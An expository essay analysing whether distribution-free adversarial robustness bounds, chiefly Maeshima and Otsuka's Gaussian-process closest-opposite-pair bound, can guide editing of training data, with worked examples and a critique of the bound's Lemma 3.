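# Can distribution-free robustness bounds for classifiers guide the design of training data?

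## Robustness bounds, training data and the meaning of "distribution-free"

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. In image recognition, the change is often too small for a person to see. Engineers train classifiers to withstand such changes, and theorists prove robustness bounds, which are theorems about how often an attack can succeed or how well any defence could do. Many of these theorems assume something about the data, for example that the images of each class spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. A distribution-free bound assumes nothing about the probability distribution that produced the data.

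Some bounds of this kind depend on the training set. Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, proved an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds against one type of classifier. The bound holds regardless of how the data are distributed, but it depends on the distance between the two closest training examples with different labels. Maeshima and Otsuka intend their approach to show how robustness changes when someone removes or moves training data. If it does, a person assembling a dataset could use the bound to choose which examples to drop, move or add before training.

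### Perturbations and robust error

A norm defines what "slightly" means. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate of the input, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of coordinates changed. The perturbation radius $r$ is the largest change the attacker may make in the chosen norm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, at the field's usual settings. These are an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 or an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). Each colour channel has 256 brightness levels, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight levels.

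A two-feature classifier is enough to see the effect. Let it compute the score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ and answer "positive" when the score is above zero. The input (0.8, 0.9) scores 1.0, and suppose "positive" is correct. Lower both features by 0.15 and the score drops to −0.05, so the label flips. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the exact distance to the nearest flip:

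$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $p$ is the norm that measures the attack. Here that distance is 1/7, or about 0.14, in the ℓ∞ norm and 1/5 in the ℓ2 norm. At radius 0.15 the same input is therefore vulnerable to an ℓ∞ attacker and safe from an ℓ2 attacker. A robustness figure without its norm and radius means very little.

Robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, either as given or after some change within the perturbation radius. Suppose the classifier above scores four test inputs in favour of the correct label, by 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.4, and a fifth in favour of the wrong label, by 0.5. The ordinary error is one in five. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.15 can move any score by 0.15 × 7 = 1.05, which is enough to flip the predictions for the inputs at 1.0 and 0.4. The robust error is therefore three in five,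 and robust accuracy, which is one minus robust error, is 40%.

An attacker can change a classifier's score more when the input has more coordinates. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. If a linear classifier puts a weight of only 0.01 on each, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 moves the score by about 0.96, although each coordinate contributes only about 0.0003. Zhao uses the same calculation to argue that adversarial examples are not a numerical accident, because when a model adds up many weak features, an attacker can push all of them in the same direction at once.

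Definitions of robustness differ a little between papers. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three criteria for a successful attack: the prediction changes, the prediction is wrong for the perturbed input, or the prediction differs from the true label of the original input. The three nearly coincide for an accurate classifier and small changes, but differ more for inaccurate classifiers. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, point out that only a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, has predictions that are stable everywhere. They therefore score a classifier by the share of inputs on which it is both correct and stable, which they call astuteness. Robust error likewise counts an input as an error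 unless the classifier is both correct and stable on it.

Robust error is also hard to measure. Running an attack shows only that some inputs are vulnerable, and a stronger attack may find more. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that a Swin-B ImageNet classifier gets 75.3% of 1,000 unchanged images right. At radius 4/255, its accuracy falls to 42.3% under a repeated gradient attack and 38.8% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, so its true robust accuracy on those images is at most 38.8%. A certificate instead proves that a given classifier's label for a given input cannot change within a stated radius. Certificates hold against every attack, including ones not yet invented, but the radius they prove is often much smaller than the true one.

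### Kernels and Gaussian processes

The classifier in Maeshima and Otsuka's theorem is a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a mean and a variance at each input from a kernel and the training examples. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The textbook by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, uses the squared exponential as its running example:

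$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The width $\ell$ is the distance over which similarity fades. With a width of 1, identical inputs have a similarity of 1, inputs at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and inputs at distance 3 have a similarity of 0.01.

The model starts from the assumption that the unknown function's values, at any finite set of inputs, follow a joint Gaussian distribution whose covariances come from the kernel. Conditioning on the training examples then gives a prediction in closed form. Write $K$ for the matrix of kernel scores between all pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ for the vector of scores between a new input $x_*$ and each training input, and $y$ for the vector of training targets. When the targets carry no noise, the formulas in the book's chapter *Regression* are

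$$\text{mean}(x_*) = k_*^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance}(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_*.$$

For targets with noise variance $\sigma^2$, $K$ becomes $K + \sigma^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks near training inputs, because the examples there carry information about the function. Only the mean depends on the targets, so flipping a label does not change the variance. Moving an input changes both the mean and the variance.

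These formulas predict real numbers, so using them for classification takes an extra step. The standard method passes a hidden Gaussian process through a function that turns any number into a probability, but the exact formulas then no longer apply and must be replaced by approximations. A shortcut is to code the two classes as numbers, say −1 and +1, and run the regression on them directly. Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018), in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, describe this shortcut as fast and accurate, but with raw outputs that are poor estimates of class probabilities. One can take the sign of the predicted mean as the label. Maeshima and Otsuka instead let the classifier draw a value at random from the predicted distribution, using the noise-free formulas. This makes the label at a fixed input random, so they can define the probability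 that a particular attack succeeds.

Suppose the inputs lie on a line, the width is 1, and there are two training examples, one at 0 with label −1 and one at 2 with label +1. At the input 0.5, the formulas give a mean of −0.65 and a variance of 0.18, so a draw from that distribution is positive about 6% of the time. An attacker who shifts the input to 1, halfway between the examples, brings the mean to zero and the chance of a positive draw to 50%. If the positive example is instead moved from 2 to 1, the input 0.5 becomes the halfway point, and the chance is 50% without an attack. The distance between opposite labels plainly matters in a model this small, but it is much less obvious whether it still matters with fifty thousand examples.

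### Three claims under one name

"Distribution-free" covers at least three different claims, and they differ in what a dataset designer can do with them.

Maeshima and Otsuka's bound can be computed directly from the training set. The theorem involves no distribution because it concerns a particular set of examples and the classifier that results from them. Although the proof holds wherever the examples came from, their source greatly affects the bound's value, since a source that produces near-identical inputs with opposite labels will produce a bad closest pair.

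A second claim is that a bound is true for every distribution. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, supply a strong recent example. They consider a learner that receives $m$ independent examples from an unknown distribution and competes with the best classifier in some family. Let $d$ be the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of how many labelings it can produce, and let $R^*$ be the smallest robust error in the family. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the robust error of their learner is at most

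$$R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{m}} + \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

for a universal constant $C$. Ordinary learning without an attacker has the same optimal rate, so robustness carries, in their words, "no additional distribution-free statistical cost". The formula contains the number of examples and no trace of which examples they are. There is a further snag for anyone who wants to edit data. The theorem assumes independent draws from the distribution on which the classifier will face its attackers, and a hand-picked subset no longer meets that condition.

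Other bounds are true for every classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, characterized the smallest error that any classifier can achieve when an adversary perturbs the inputs. For example, if a positive and a negative input lie 0.2 apart and an attacker can move each by up to 0.1, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, where any label is wrong for one of them. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, proved bounds of this kind that depend on the geometry of the class distributions. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) uses the more accurate name "classifier-agnostic" for this approach. These bounds are distribution-free only when a finite dataset replaces the unknown distribution, and the result then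 describes that dataset.

### Guarantees and limits

A guarantee is an upper bound on how often attacks on a particular classifier succeed, while a limit is a lower bound on the robust error of any classifier. *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee that holds over the whole input domain of a two-class Gaussian-process classifier. It covers ℓ0 attacks, in which the attacker alters a small number of coordinates. The results of Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal that apply to every classifier are limits. Maeshima and Otsuka call what they proved a "fundamental limitation", but their theorem is a guarantee because it limits the attacker.

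The difference between a guarantee and a limit matters when editing training data. Suppose a guarantee caps one classifier's robust error at 30%, and a limit puts every classifier's at 5% or more. An edit that lowers the cap to 20% may have improved the classifier, or may only have made it easier to prove a tighter bound for a classifier whose robust error was already 12%. Deleting ambiguous examples from a training set lowers the limit computed on that set, but it doesn't change the limit for inputs after deployment, because those still come from the same source and include ambiguous ones.

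### Data edits and five tests

A data edit removes a training example, moves it in input space, reweights it to count more or less during training, or adds a new one. Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, continually moves examples by perturbing their inputs to raise the current model's loss. Reweighting has no direct meaning for a noise-free Gaussian process, because it passes exactly through every training target. If the model includes noise, giving an example a larger noise variance has the effect of giving it a smaller weight.

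The closest opposite pair consists of the two training examples with different labels that lie nearest to each other, and the distance between them is the separation of the training set:

$$\min_{i,j\,:\,y_i \neq y_j} \|x_i - x_j\|.$$

A bound is of practical use for choosing data edits if it meets five conditions.

1. Someone can compute it. Finding the closest opposite pair among $n$ examples takes at most about $n^2/2$ distance calculations. Fitting an exact Gaussian process takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, and Rasmussen and Williams fell back on an approximation for a robot-arm dataset of 44,484 examples. The $R^*$ in Hanneke and Shaeiri's formula depends on the unknown distribution, so one can only estimate it.

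2. It is not vacuous, meaning that it excludes something. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examine a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues for inputs in a unit cube. For nearly any classifier, an input from a given class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance $r$ with probability at least $1 - U e^{-\pi r^2}/(2\pi r)$, where $U$ is the highest value of the class's probability density. If the class fills the cube evenly, $U$ is 1, and at $r = 1$ the probability is at least 99.3%. If the class fills only a thousandth of the cube, $U$ is 1,000 and the formula gives −5.9, which is true of any probability. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a rapidly shrinking share of the space as resolution rises, which is the case where the theorem has no force.

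3. It changes when someone edits the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound has the same sample-size term for any two training sets of equal size, so it cannot rank one edit above another.

4. The change shows up in the retrained classifier. A ceiling on attack success can fall from 90% to 80% while the actual rate stays at 30%. The only way to find out is to edit the data, train again and attack the result.

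5. Accuracy survives. Deleting one of two classes removes every opposite pair, and a classifier with one label left to give is immune to attack and useless. Milder versions of this trade are routine. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel examined at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 average 87.5% on unchanged images, 7.6 points below ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar architecture, and 53.4% under attack. On ImageNet the corresponding gap is 8.5 points. Any edit that a bound recommends has to justify its own cost on top of that.

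## A bound set by the closest pair of opposite labels

The bound in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples* depends on the kernel, the size of the perturbation, and the distance between two training examples with different labels. The rest of the training set affects the bound through a single number, ε, and the bound is meaningful only when ε is small. The proof starts from a model with two training examples and then adds the others back.

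### Two training examples

An attacker takes a training example $x_1$ with label +1 and moves it a distance $r$, to $x_*$. The classifier answers with the sign of its random draw, so if the predicted mean there is $\mu$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the attack succeeds with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Only the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ matters. A ratio of 0 gives the attacker a 50% chance, a ratio of 1 gives 16%, 2 gives 2.3% and 3 gives about 0.1%. To cap the attacker's chances, one has to show that the ratio cannot fall too low.

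Maeshima and Otsuka use the squared exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, with two parameters:

$$k(x, x') = \theta_1 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{\theta_2}\right).$$

The scale $\theta_1$ is the variance that the model predicts far from all training data, and $\theta_2$ is twice the square of the width. Distances are Euclidean, so the theorem is about ℓ2 attacks. It can also cover an ℓ∞ attacker, but only with a much larger Euclidean radius. On a CIFAR-10 picture with values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74.

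Suppose first that the training set contains only $x_1$ and one example $x_2$ with label −1. The prediction at $x_*$ then depends on the scale and three similarities. Write $s$ for the similarity between the two training examples, $a$ for the similarity between $x_*$ and its starting point $x_1$, and $b$ for the similarity between $x_*$ and the opposite example $x_2$. The kernel matrix is two by two, so one can invert it by hand:

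$$K^{-1} y = \frac{1}{\theta_1^2 - s^2}\begin{pmatrix} \theta_1 & -s \\ -s & \theta_1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\theta_1 - s}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Putting this into the standard formulas for a noise-free Gaussian process gives

$$\mu_2 = \frac{a - b}{\theta_1 - s}, \qquad \sigma_2^2 = \theta_1 - \frac{\theta_1(a^2 + b^2) - 2sab}{\theta_1^2 - s^2}.$$

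The subscript 2 means these are the values for two examples. If the attacker has not moved, $a$ equals $\theta_1$ and $b$ equals $s$, so the mean is 1, the variance is zero and the attack cannot succeed. As $x_*$ moves towards $x_2$, $a$ shrinks and $b$ grows until they are equal at the halfway point.

For example, if both kernel parameters are 1 and the two examples are a distance of 1 apart, then $s$ is 0.368. An attacker who moves 0.1 straight towards the opposite example gets $a$ = 0.990 and $b$ = 0.445. The mean is then 0.862, the standard deviation 0.111 and the ratio 7.78, which corresponds to a success probability of about 4 in $10^{15}$. A move of 0.3 raises that probability to 4.2% and a move of 0.5 raises it to 50%, so most of the change happens over a short stretch of the path.

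The attack starts at a training example, whose label the model reproduces exactly. An input that arrives after deployment is usually not a training example, but the formula can still cover it if it lies close to one. If a new input is 0.3 from a training example of its own class and the attacker can move it by 0.1, the attacked input is at most 0.4 from that training example, so one has to evaluate the bound at 0.4 instead of 0.1. For images, the distance from a new input to a training example can easily be much larger than the distance the attacker can move it.

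### Adding the rest of the training set

A real training set has thousands of other examples, and each affects the prediction at $x_*$. Extra noise-free observations never increase a Gaussian process's variance, whatever their labels, so the full model's variance at $x_*$ is at most $\sigma_2^2$. As long as the mean is positive, a smaller variance makes a draw with the wrong sign less likely, so using $\sigma_2$ in place of the full model's standard deviation never underestimates that probability.

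The other examples can move the mean at $x_*$ up or down. Maeshima and Otsuka assume that all of them together shift it by at most ε (Assumption 1), so the true mean is at least $\mu_2 - \varepsilon$.

That leaves the attacker's choice of direction. Every perturbation of length $r$ gives the same $a$, because $a$ depends only on the distance from $x_1$. The directions differ in $b$, which is largest when the attacker heads straight for the opposite example. Lemma 3 in the paper is meant to show that this straight path is also the attacker's best one. If so, one can compute $b$ from the separation $d$ between the two examples:

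$$b = \theta_1 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(d - r)^2}{\theta_2}\right).$$

Combining the three steps gives the bound:

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{\mu_2 - \varepsilon}{\sigma_2}\right), \qquad \mu_2 > \varepsilon.$$

If ε is as large as the two-example mean, the right-hand side is at least 50%, which is no better than the guarantee from a coin toss.

Theorem 2 extends the result to a whole training set by using only the distance between the closest two examples with opposite labels. This is attractive to anyone who wants to edit data because it singles out two examples among thousands. The extension also relies on the bound getting worse as the pair gets closer, since otherwise the closest pair would not be the one that limits the classifier.

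### The ImageNet experiment

Maeshima and Otsuka tested the bound on ten ImageNet classes with 500 images each. Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs of an attacked class and a target class. They used the Gaussian kernel with six settings, combining a scale of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 with a $\theta_2$ of 10 or 50. Depending on the setting, the bound held for between 98.98% and 99.99% of the points.

An upper bound has no exceptions when its assumptions hold, so even a few exceptions need explaining. The most likely explanation is that the other examples sometimes shifted the mean by more than the calculation allowed. This fits where the exceptions were found. Their mean distance to the other class ranged from 18.6 to 50.8, compared with 89.7 for all points. An image near the other class probably has several examples with the opposite label close by, and the formula accounts for only one of them. Someone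 editing the dataset would look at these images first, so the bound is least reliable where it would guide the most decisions.

The size of the perturbation is harder to pin down. The experiment used the value 10, and it makes a large difference whether this is the distance or its square. The published bound values allow a check. Under these settings the formula gives its lowest value when the opposite example is infinitely far away and ε is zero. In that case $s$ and $b$ vanish and the ratio simplifies to

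$$\frac{\mu_2}{\sigma_2} = \frac{e^{-r^2/\theta_2}}{\sqrt{\theta_1\left(1 - e^{-2r^2/\theta_2}\right)}}.$$

No pair of images can produce a bound below the value that this ratio gives. The lowest possible bounds under the two readings are:

| $\theta_2$ | Scale $\theta_1$ | Lowest possible bound if the distance is 10 | Lowest possible bound if the squared distance is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.105 |
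| 10 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.288 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.346 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.000003 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.077 |

All six published values are below the minimums the formula gives for a distance of 10, but all six are possible for a squared distance of 10. A positive ε would only raise the minimums, so it cannot explain the low values. The attacker therefore seems to have moved the images by about 3.2, rather than the 10 a reader might assume. However, if the experiment's code left the distance in the kernel unsquared, a distance of 10 fits equally well.

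The same doubt applies to the distances quoted for the exceptions, the smallest of which is 18.6. If 18.6 is a plain distance and the exponent squares it, the similarity between the two examples under the wider kernel ($\theta_2$ = 50) is about a thousandth of its maximum. The opposite example would then hardly affect the prediction, and the experiment would be weak evidence on whether separation matters. If the exponent contains 18.6 itself, the similarity is 69% of its maximum and separation matters a great deal. The second reading seems more consistent with the exceptions clustering near the other class, but the published figures don't show which reading is correct.

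### What ε leaves out

According to the abstract, the upper bound holds "regardless of the distribution of the sample dataset". This is true of the formula once ε is fixed. But ε depends on where the other training examples lie, and therefore on the training distribution, as Maeshima and Otsuka concede. The value of the bound therefore still depends on the distribution through ε.

Adding a training example can lower the prediction at an attacked point even if the distance between the closest opposite examples stays the same. Suppose a positive training example lies at 0 on a line and a negative one at 0.5, with both kernel parameters equal to 1. If an attacker moves the positive example to 0.1, the predicted mean there is 0.62. Adding a second positive example at 1 to the training set keeps the closest distance at 0.5 but lowers the mean at 0.1 to 0.38. The predicted curve must now turn back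 up at 0.5, and the smooth curve that does this falls more steeply before that point. So ε must be at least 0.24 for this training set, whereas it was zero for the first.

Two training sets with the same distance between their closest oppositely labeled points can therefore have quite different guarantees. The value of ε tends to be large when the source's labels alternate over short distances, and small when the source has two compact, distant classes.

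Measuring ε instead of assuming it requires fitting the Gaussian process to the full training set, computing its mean at every input the attacker can reach, and comparing the result with the two-example mean. This calculation already gives the true mean, and the same matrix can be used to compute the true variance, so the attack's success probability at any given input can be found without the bound. Finding the worst input within a region takes a further search, and branch-and-bound methods can compute the range of a Gaussian process's predictions there to any desired accuracy. The closest-pair formula is therefore unnecessary for certifying a particular trained model. It might be useful for assessing a dataset before training, but that requires a reason to think ε is small without having fitted the model.

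A narrow kernel gives a reason for ε to be small. If similarity fades well before it reaches the next training example, the other examples cannot shift the mean much. But with a kernel that narrow, the mean is near zero at any new image that isn't very close to a training image, and the sampling classifier is more or less guessing there. Assumption 1 is easiest to satisfy for a model that has memorised its training set and learned little else. Wider kernels generalise better, but they let many examples affect each prediction, and then there is no particular reason for ε to be small.

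### Lowering the bound without changing the decisions

Maeshima and Otsuka also report that the bound changes with the kernel's parameters, and the table above shows by how much. With $\theta_2$ at 50, reducing the scale from 1 to 0.1 cuts the lowest possible bound from 0.077 to 0.000003, a factor of more than 20,000 and apparently a large gain in robustness.

The gain comes entirely from the random draw. Multiplying the scale by a constant multiplies $s$, $a$ and $b$ by the same constant, which cancels out of the mean, but the variance shrinks in proportion to the scale. With any number of training examples, the predicted mean stays the same at every input and only the variance changes, so the decision boundary, where the mean crosses zero, does not move.

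In practice, one would normally use a classifier that takes the sign of the mean, and reducing the scale changes none of its answers, including those on adversarial examples. The sampling classifier becomes harder to fool at inputs where the mean has the right sign, but only because it makes fewer random mistakes there. At inputs where an attacker has pushed the mean across zero, a smaller scale makes the wrong answer more likely.

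So a comparison of two training sets by this bound needs a fixed scale, and even then the percentages depend on an arbitrary choice. There is a cleaner way to read the theorem. Let the scale shrink towards zero, so that the sampling classifier turns into the ordinary one. The bound then goes to zero whenever $\mu_2$ exceeds ε, and what remains is a yes-or-no guarantee: no attack of length $r$ can flip the label of $x_1$ as long as

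$$\frac{a - b}{\theta_1 - s} > \varepsilon,$$

with $b$ taken along the straight path.

If ε is zero, this condition requires only that the perturbed input stay closer to its own training example than to the opposite one. The guaranteed radius is then half the distance between the two examples, the same as for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. A positive ε reduces the radius. For two examples a distance of 1 apart, with both kernel parameters equal to 1, an ε of 0.5 reduces it from 0.5 to about 0.29. The Gaussian process contributes the allowance for other examples, and the rest of the bound is the familiar rule that an attacker must move an input at least halfway to the opposite example.

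### The attacker's best direction

Lemma 3, which states that the straight path is the attacker's best, has a more technical problem. The printed proof uses the inequality $k(x_1, x_*) < k(x_1, x_2)$, or $a < s$ in the notation above. This means the perturbed input $x_*$ is less similar to its starting point $x_1$ than the opposite example $x_2$ is, so the attacker has moved the input further than the distance between the two examples. Adversarial perturbations are supposed to be small, and for a small perturbation the inequality is reversed.

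One can check directly when the lemma is true. All directions share the same $a$, so the question is whether the ratio $\mu_2/\sigma_2$ falls as $b$ rises. Differentiating with respect to $b$ shows that it does so only while

$$a(a + b) < \theta_1(\theta_1 + s).$$

This condition always holds when $a < s$, so the printed argument's conclusion is correct in the case it covers. But for any fixed pair of examples, the condition fails along the straight path once the perturbation is small enough.

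The earlier example, with the pair a distance of 1 apart and a perturbation of 0.1, is such a case. Moving straight toward the opposite example gives a ratio of 7.78, while moving at an angle of about 69 degrees to that line gives 6.88, which is better for the attacker. The mean is higher in the angled direction, 0.95 instead of 0.86, but the standard deviation rises proportionally more, from 0.111 to 0.138. The model's uncertainty is fairly low between two training examples because both provide information there. It is higher off to the side, and a classifier that draws at random makes more mistakes where uncertainty is higher.

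The problem makes no practical difference in this example, because the success probabilities are roughly 3 in $10^{12}$ and 4 in $10^{15}$, both effectively zero. It also doesn't seem to have affected the ImageNet experiment, because the perturbations there were large relative to the kernel's width. With a squared distance of 10 and either value of $\theta_2$, the lemma's condition holds at every separation.

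It matters more when the scale is larger. With the scale raised to 10 and everything else unchanged, the same two attacks succeed with probabilities of 0.7% and 1.5%, so the stated bound is too low by half. For closer pairs the discrepancy grows quickly. These are the success probabilities at scale 10 for a perturbation of 0.1, with no other training examples:

| Distance between the opposite examples | Attack straight towards the opposite example | Attack in the best direction |
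|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.007% | 4.9% |

A scale of 10 is a strange choice for targets of −1 and +1, and the experiment never went above 1, but the middle column is still worrying. As the two examples get closer, the bound from the straight-path formula falls, which would mean that a close opposite pair protects the classifier. The true risk rises, as expected. Under the same settings, an isolated training example with no opposite nearby faces a risk of 1.3%. If a training set contained both such an example and a pair 0.5 apart, the closest-pair formula would cap the risk from every attack at 0.02%, and the isolated example alone would exceed that cap many times over. Theorem 2's step from one pair to the whole training set therefore fails here too.

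The repair is not difficult, at least when ε is zero. Where the condition fails on the straight path, the attacker does best in the direction where its two sides are equal. Substituting the corresponding value of $b$ gives the smallest ratio the attacker can reach:

$$\left(\frac{\mu_2}{\sigma_2}\right)^2 = \frac{2a^2 - \theta_1(\theta_1 + s)}{(\theta_1 - s)(\theta_1^2 - a^2)}.$$

For the pair a distance of 1 apart, this gives the correct value of 6.88. The expression falls as $s$ rises, so closer pairs are always worse, which is consistent with the intuition behind the theorem. The original formula remains valid where the condition holds. The yes-or-no guarantee for the ordinary classifier needs no correction, because it involves only the mean, which is lowest on the straight path.

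The work later appeared in Nakano and Suzumura (2025), *New Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a symposium held in Osaka in May 2025. Its new title refers to "probabilistic models" and "implications from Gaussian processes". In *AIセキュリティの研究* ("Research on AI security"), a short project summary for fiscal 2025, Otsuka restates the bound and describes the ImageNet results as agreeing well with the theory. Otsuka's wording is more careful than that of the 2024 abstract, because it limits the result to attacks on a specific dataset under a particular kernel. Otsuka does not mention a correction to Lemma 3, and it is unclear whether the published proof contains one.

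Otsuka also describes a follow-up that changes the inputs instead of the training set. It builds on the dimpled manifold model, a proposal by Shamir and colleagues that natural inputs lie on a thin surface within the input space and adversarial examples lie off it. The defence projects each input back onto the surface with an isometric autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs inputs while preserving distances. Otsuka reports that the defence improves robustness without any loss in the original predictions, both in theory and in experiments on Gaussian processes. If natural images do lie on such a surface, the projection would also undo much of the kind of sideways attack that Lemma 3 misses, when that attack leads off the surface.

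## What the bound recommends when an example is removed or moved

With ε held at zero, Maeshima and Otsuka's formula depends on the training set only through its separation, so an edit improves the bound only if it increases the smallest distance between examples with opposite labels. How much a given increase improves the bound depends on the initial separation.

### The value of extra separation

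Take the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/50)$, which has a scale of 1 and a width of 5, and an attacker who moves a training example a distance of 3 towards the closest example of the other class. The similarity between the attacked input and its starting point is then $a = e^{-9/50} = 0.835$, whatever the separation. If the pair is 8 apart, the similarity between the two examples is $s = 0.278$, and the similarity between the attacked input and the opposite example is $b = 0.607$. The two-example formulas give a mean of 0.317 and a standard deviation of 0.388, so the bound is $\Phi(-0.817)$, or 20.7%. The same calculation at other separations gives:

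| Separation | Mean | Standard deviation | Bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.000 | 0.248 | 50.0% |
| 7 | 0.175 | 0.323 | 29.4% |
| 8 | 0.317 | 0.388 | 20.7% |
| 10 | 0.532 | 0.482 | 13.5% |
| 12 | 0.675 | 0.529 | 10.1% |
| 15 | 0.788 | 0.548 | 7.5% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 0.550 | 6.5% |
| 90 | 0.835 | 0.550 | 6.4% |

In every row the straight path is the attacker's best direction, so the problem with Lemma 3 doesn't affect these figures.

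Increasing the separation from 8 to 12 halves the bound, but increasing it from 20 to 90 lowers it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Once the pair is about four kernel widths apart, $s$ and $b$ are practically zero, which leaves a mean of $a$ and a variance of $1 - a^2$. The bound then depends only on the kernel and the size of the perturbation, not on the other class. The remaining 6.4% reflects the model's uncertainty at the attacked input, which is at a distance of 3 from the only example that still affects the prediction there.

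The images in the ImageNet experiment were 89.7 from the other class on average. If that figure is a plain distance, it is far into the flat part of the table, so editing such a dataset would barely change the bound unless the dataset also contained some much closer pairs.

Changing the attacker or the kernel has a much larger effect. If the attacker can move an input by 2 instead of 3, the lowest possible bound drops from 6.4% to 0.8%. If the perturbation stays at 3 and the kernel's width doubles to 10, the lowest possible bound drops to 0.06%. This complicates comparisons between training sets because practitioners usually fit the width to the data, so an edit can change the width, and the bound may move for that reason alone. Holding the width fixed avoids this problem, but the edited dataset then has a kernel chosen for a different dataset.

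For the ordinary classifier, which takes the sign of the mean, extra separation stops helping even sooner. When ε is zero, an attacker who can move a training example by 3 always fails if the separation is more than 6, so a training set with a separation of 7 has the same guarantee against that attacker as one with a separation of 90.

### One edit at a time

Three training examples on a line are enough to compare the bound with an edit's actual effect. Suppose two are positive, at −4 and 0, and one is negative, at 8, with the same kernel as before. An attacker takes an input at 0, whose correct label is positive, and moves it to 3. The last column of the table gives the exact probability that the retrained model misclassifies the attacked input when it draws a label at random from its prediction.

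| Edit | Separation | Closest-pair bound | Actual success of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Remove the example at −4 | 8 | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| Move the example at −4 to −10 | 8 | 20.7% | 24.6% |
| Remove the example at 0 | 12 | 10.1% | 63.4% |

The only edit that improves the bound is by far the worst for the attacked input.

Removing the example at 0 makes −4 and 8 the closest opposite pair and halves the bound. The new bound is correct for attacks that start at one of the two remaining training examples. But the source that produced an input at 0 will presumably produce more, and the model no longer has an example there. Its error rate on unperturbed inputs at 0 rises from zero to 23%. When the attacker moves such an input to 3, it is closer to the negative example than to the remaining positive one. The mean at 3 is now −0.24, down from 0.29 before the removal,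 so the ordinary classifier gets the input wrong too.

In a large dataset, the bound would also improve much less. After one member of the closest pair is removed, the next closest pair determines the bound, and that pair is often only slightly further apart. Going from 8 to 8.5 lowers the bound from 20.7% to 18.2%. To reach 10.1%, someone would have to remove a member of every opposite pair closer than 12. The formula also treats the two members of a pair identically, so it gives no reason to delete one rather than the other, even if only one is mislabelled.

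**Removing any other example.** The example at −4 is not in the closest pair, so removing it leaves the bound at 20.7%. The actual success rate rises from 16.0% to 20.7% because the model has less information, which raises its variance at the attacked input from 0.085 to 0.150. The formula uses the two-example variance of 0.150 in both cases, so it does not include the benefit of the other examples or the harm of removing them.

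**Moving an example.** Moving the closest pair apart has the same effect on the formula as removing one of them, until another pair becomes the closest. Moving any other example changes the classifier but leaves the bound unchanged, unless the move creates a closer opposite pair. With the example at −4 moved to −10, the attack succeeds 24.6% of the time, which is more than the supposed upper bound. The bound fails here because ε was set to zero. To pass through +1 at both −10 and 0, the predicted curve rises to about 1.2 between them, so it is already falling when it reaches 0. The mean at the attacked input is therefore 0.05 lower than the two-example formula predicts, and the distant example reduces the variance too little to compensate.

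Adding an example can reduce the separation or leave it unchanged, but cannot increase it. With ε fixed, adding examples therefore never improves the bound, even if they are a thousand correctly labelled examples in a region where there were none before.

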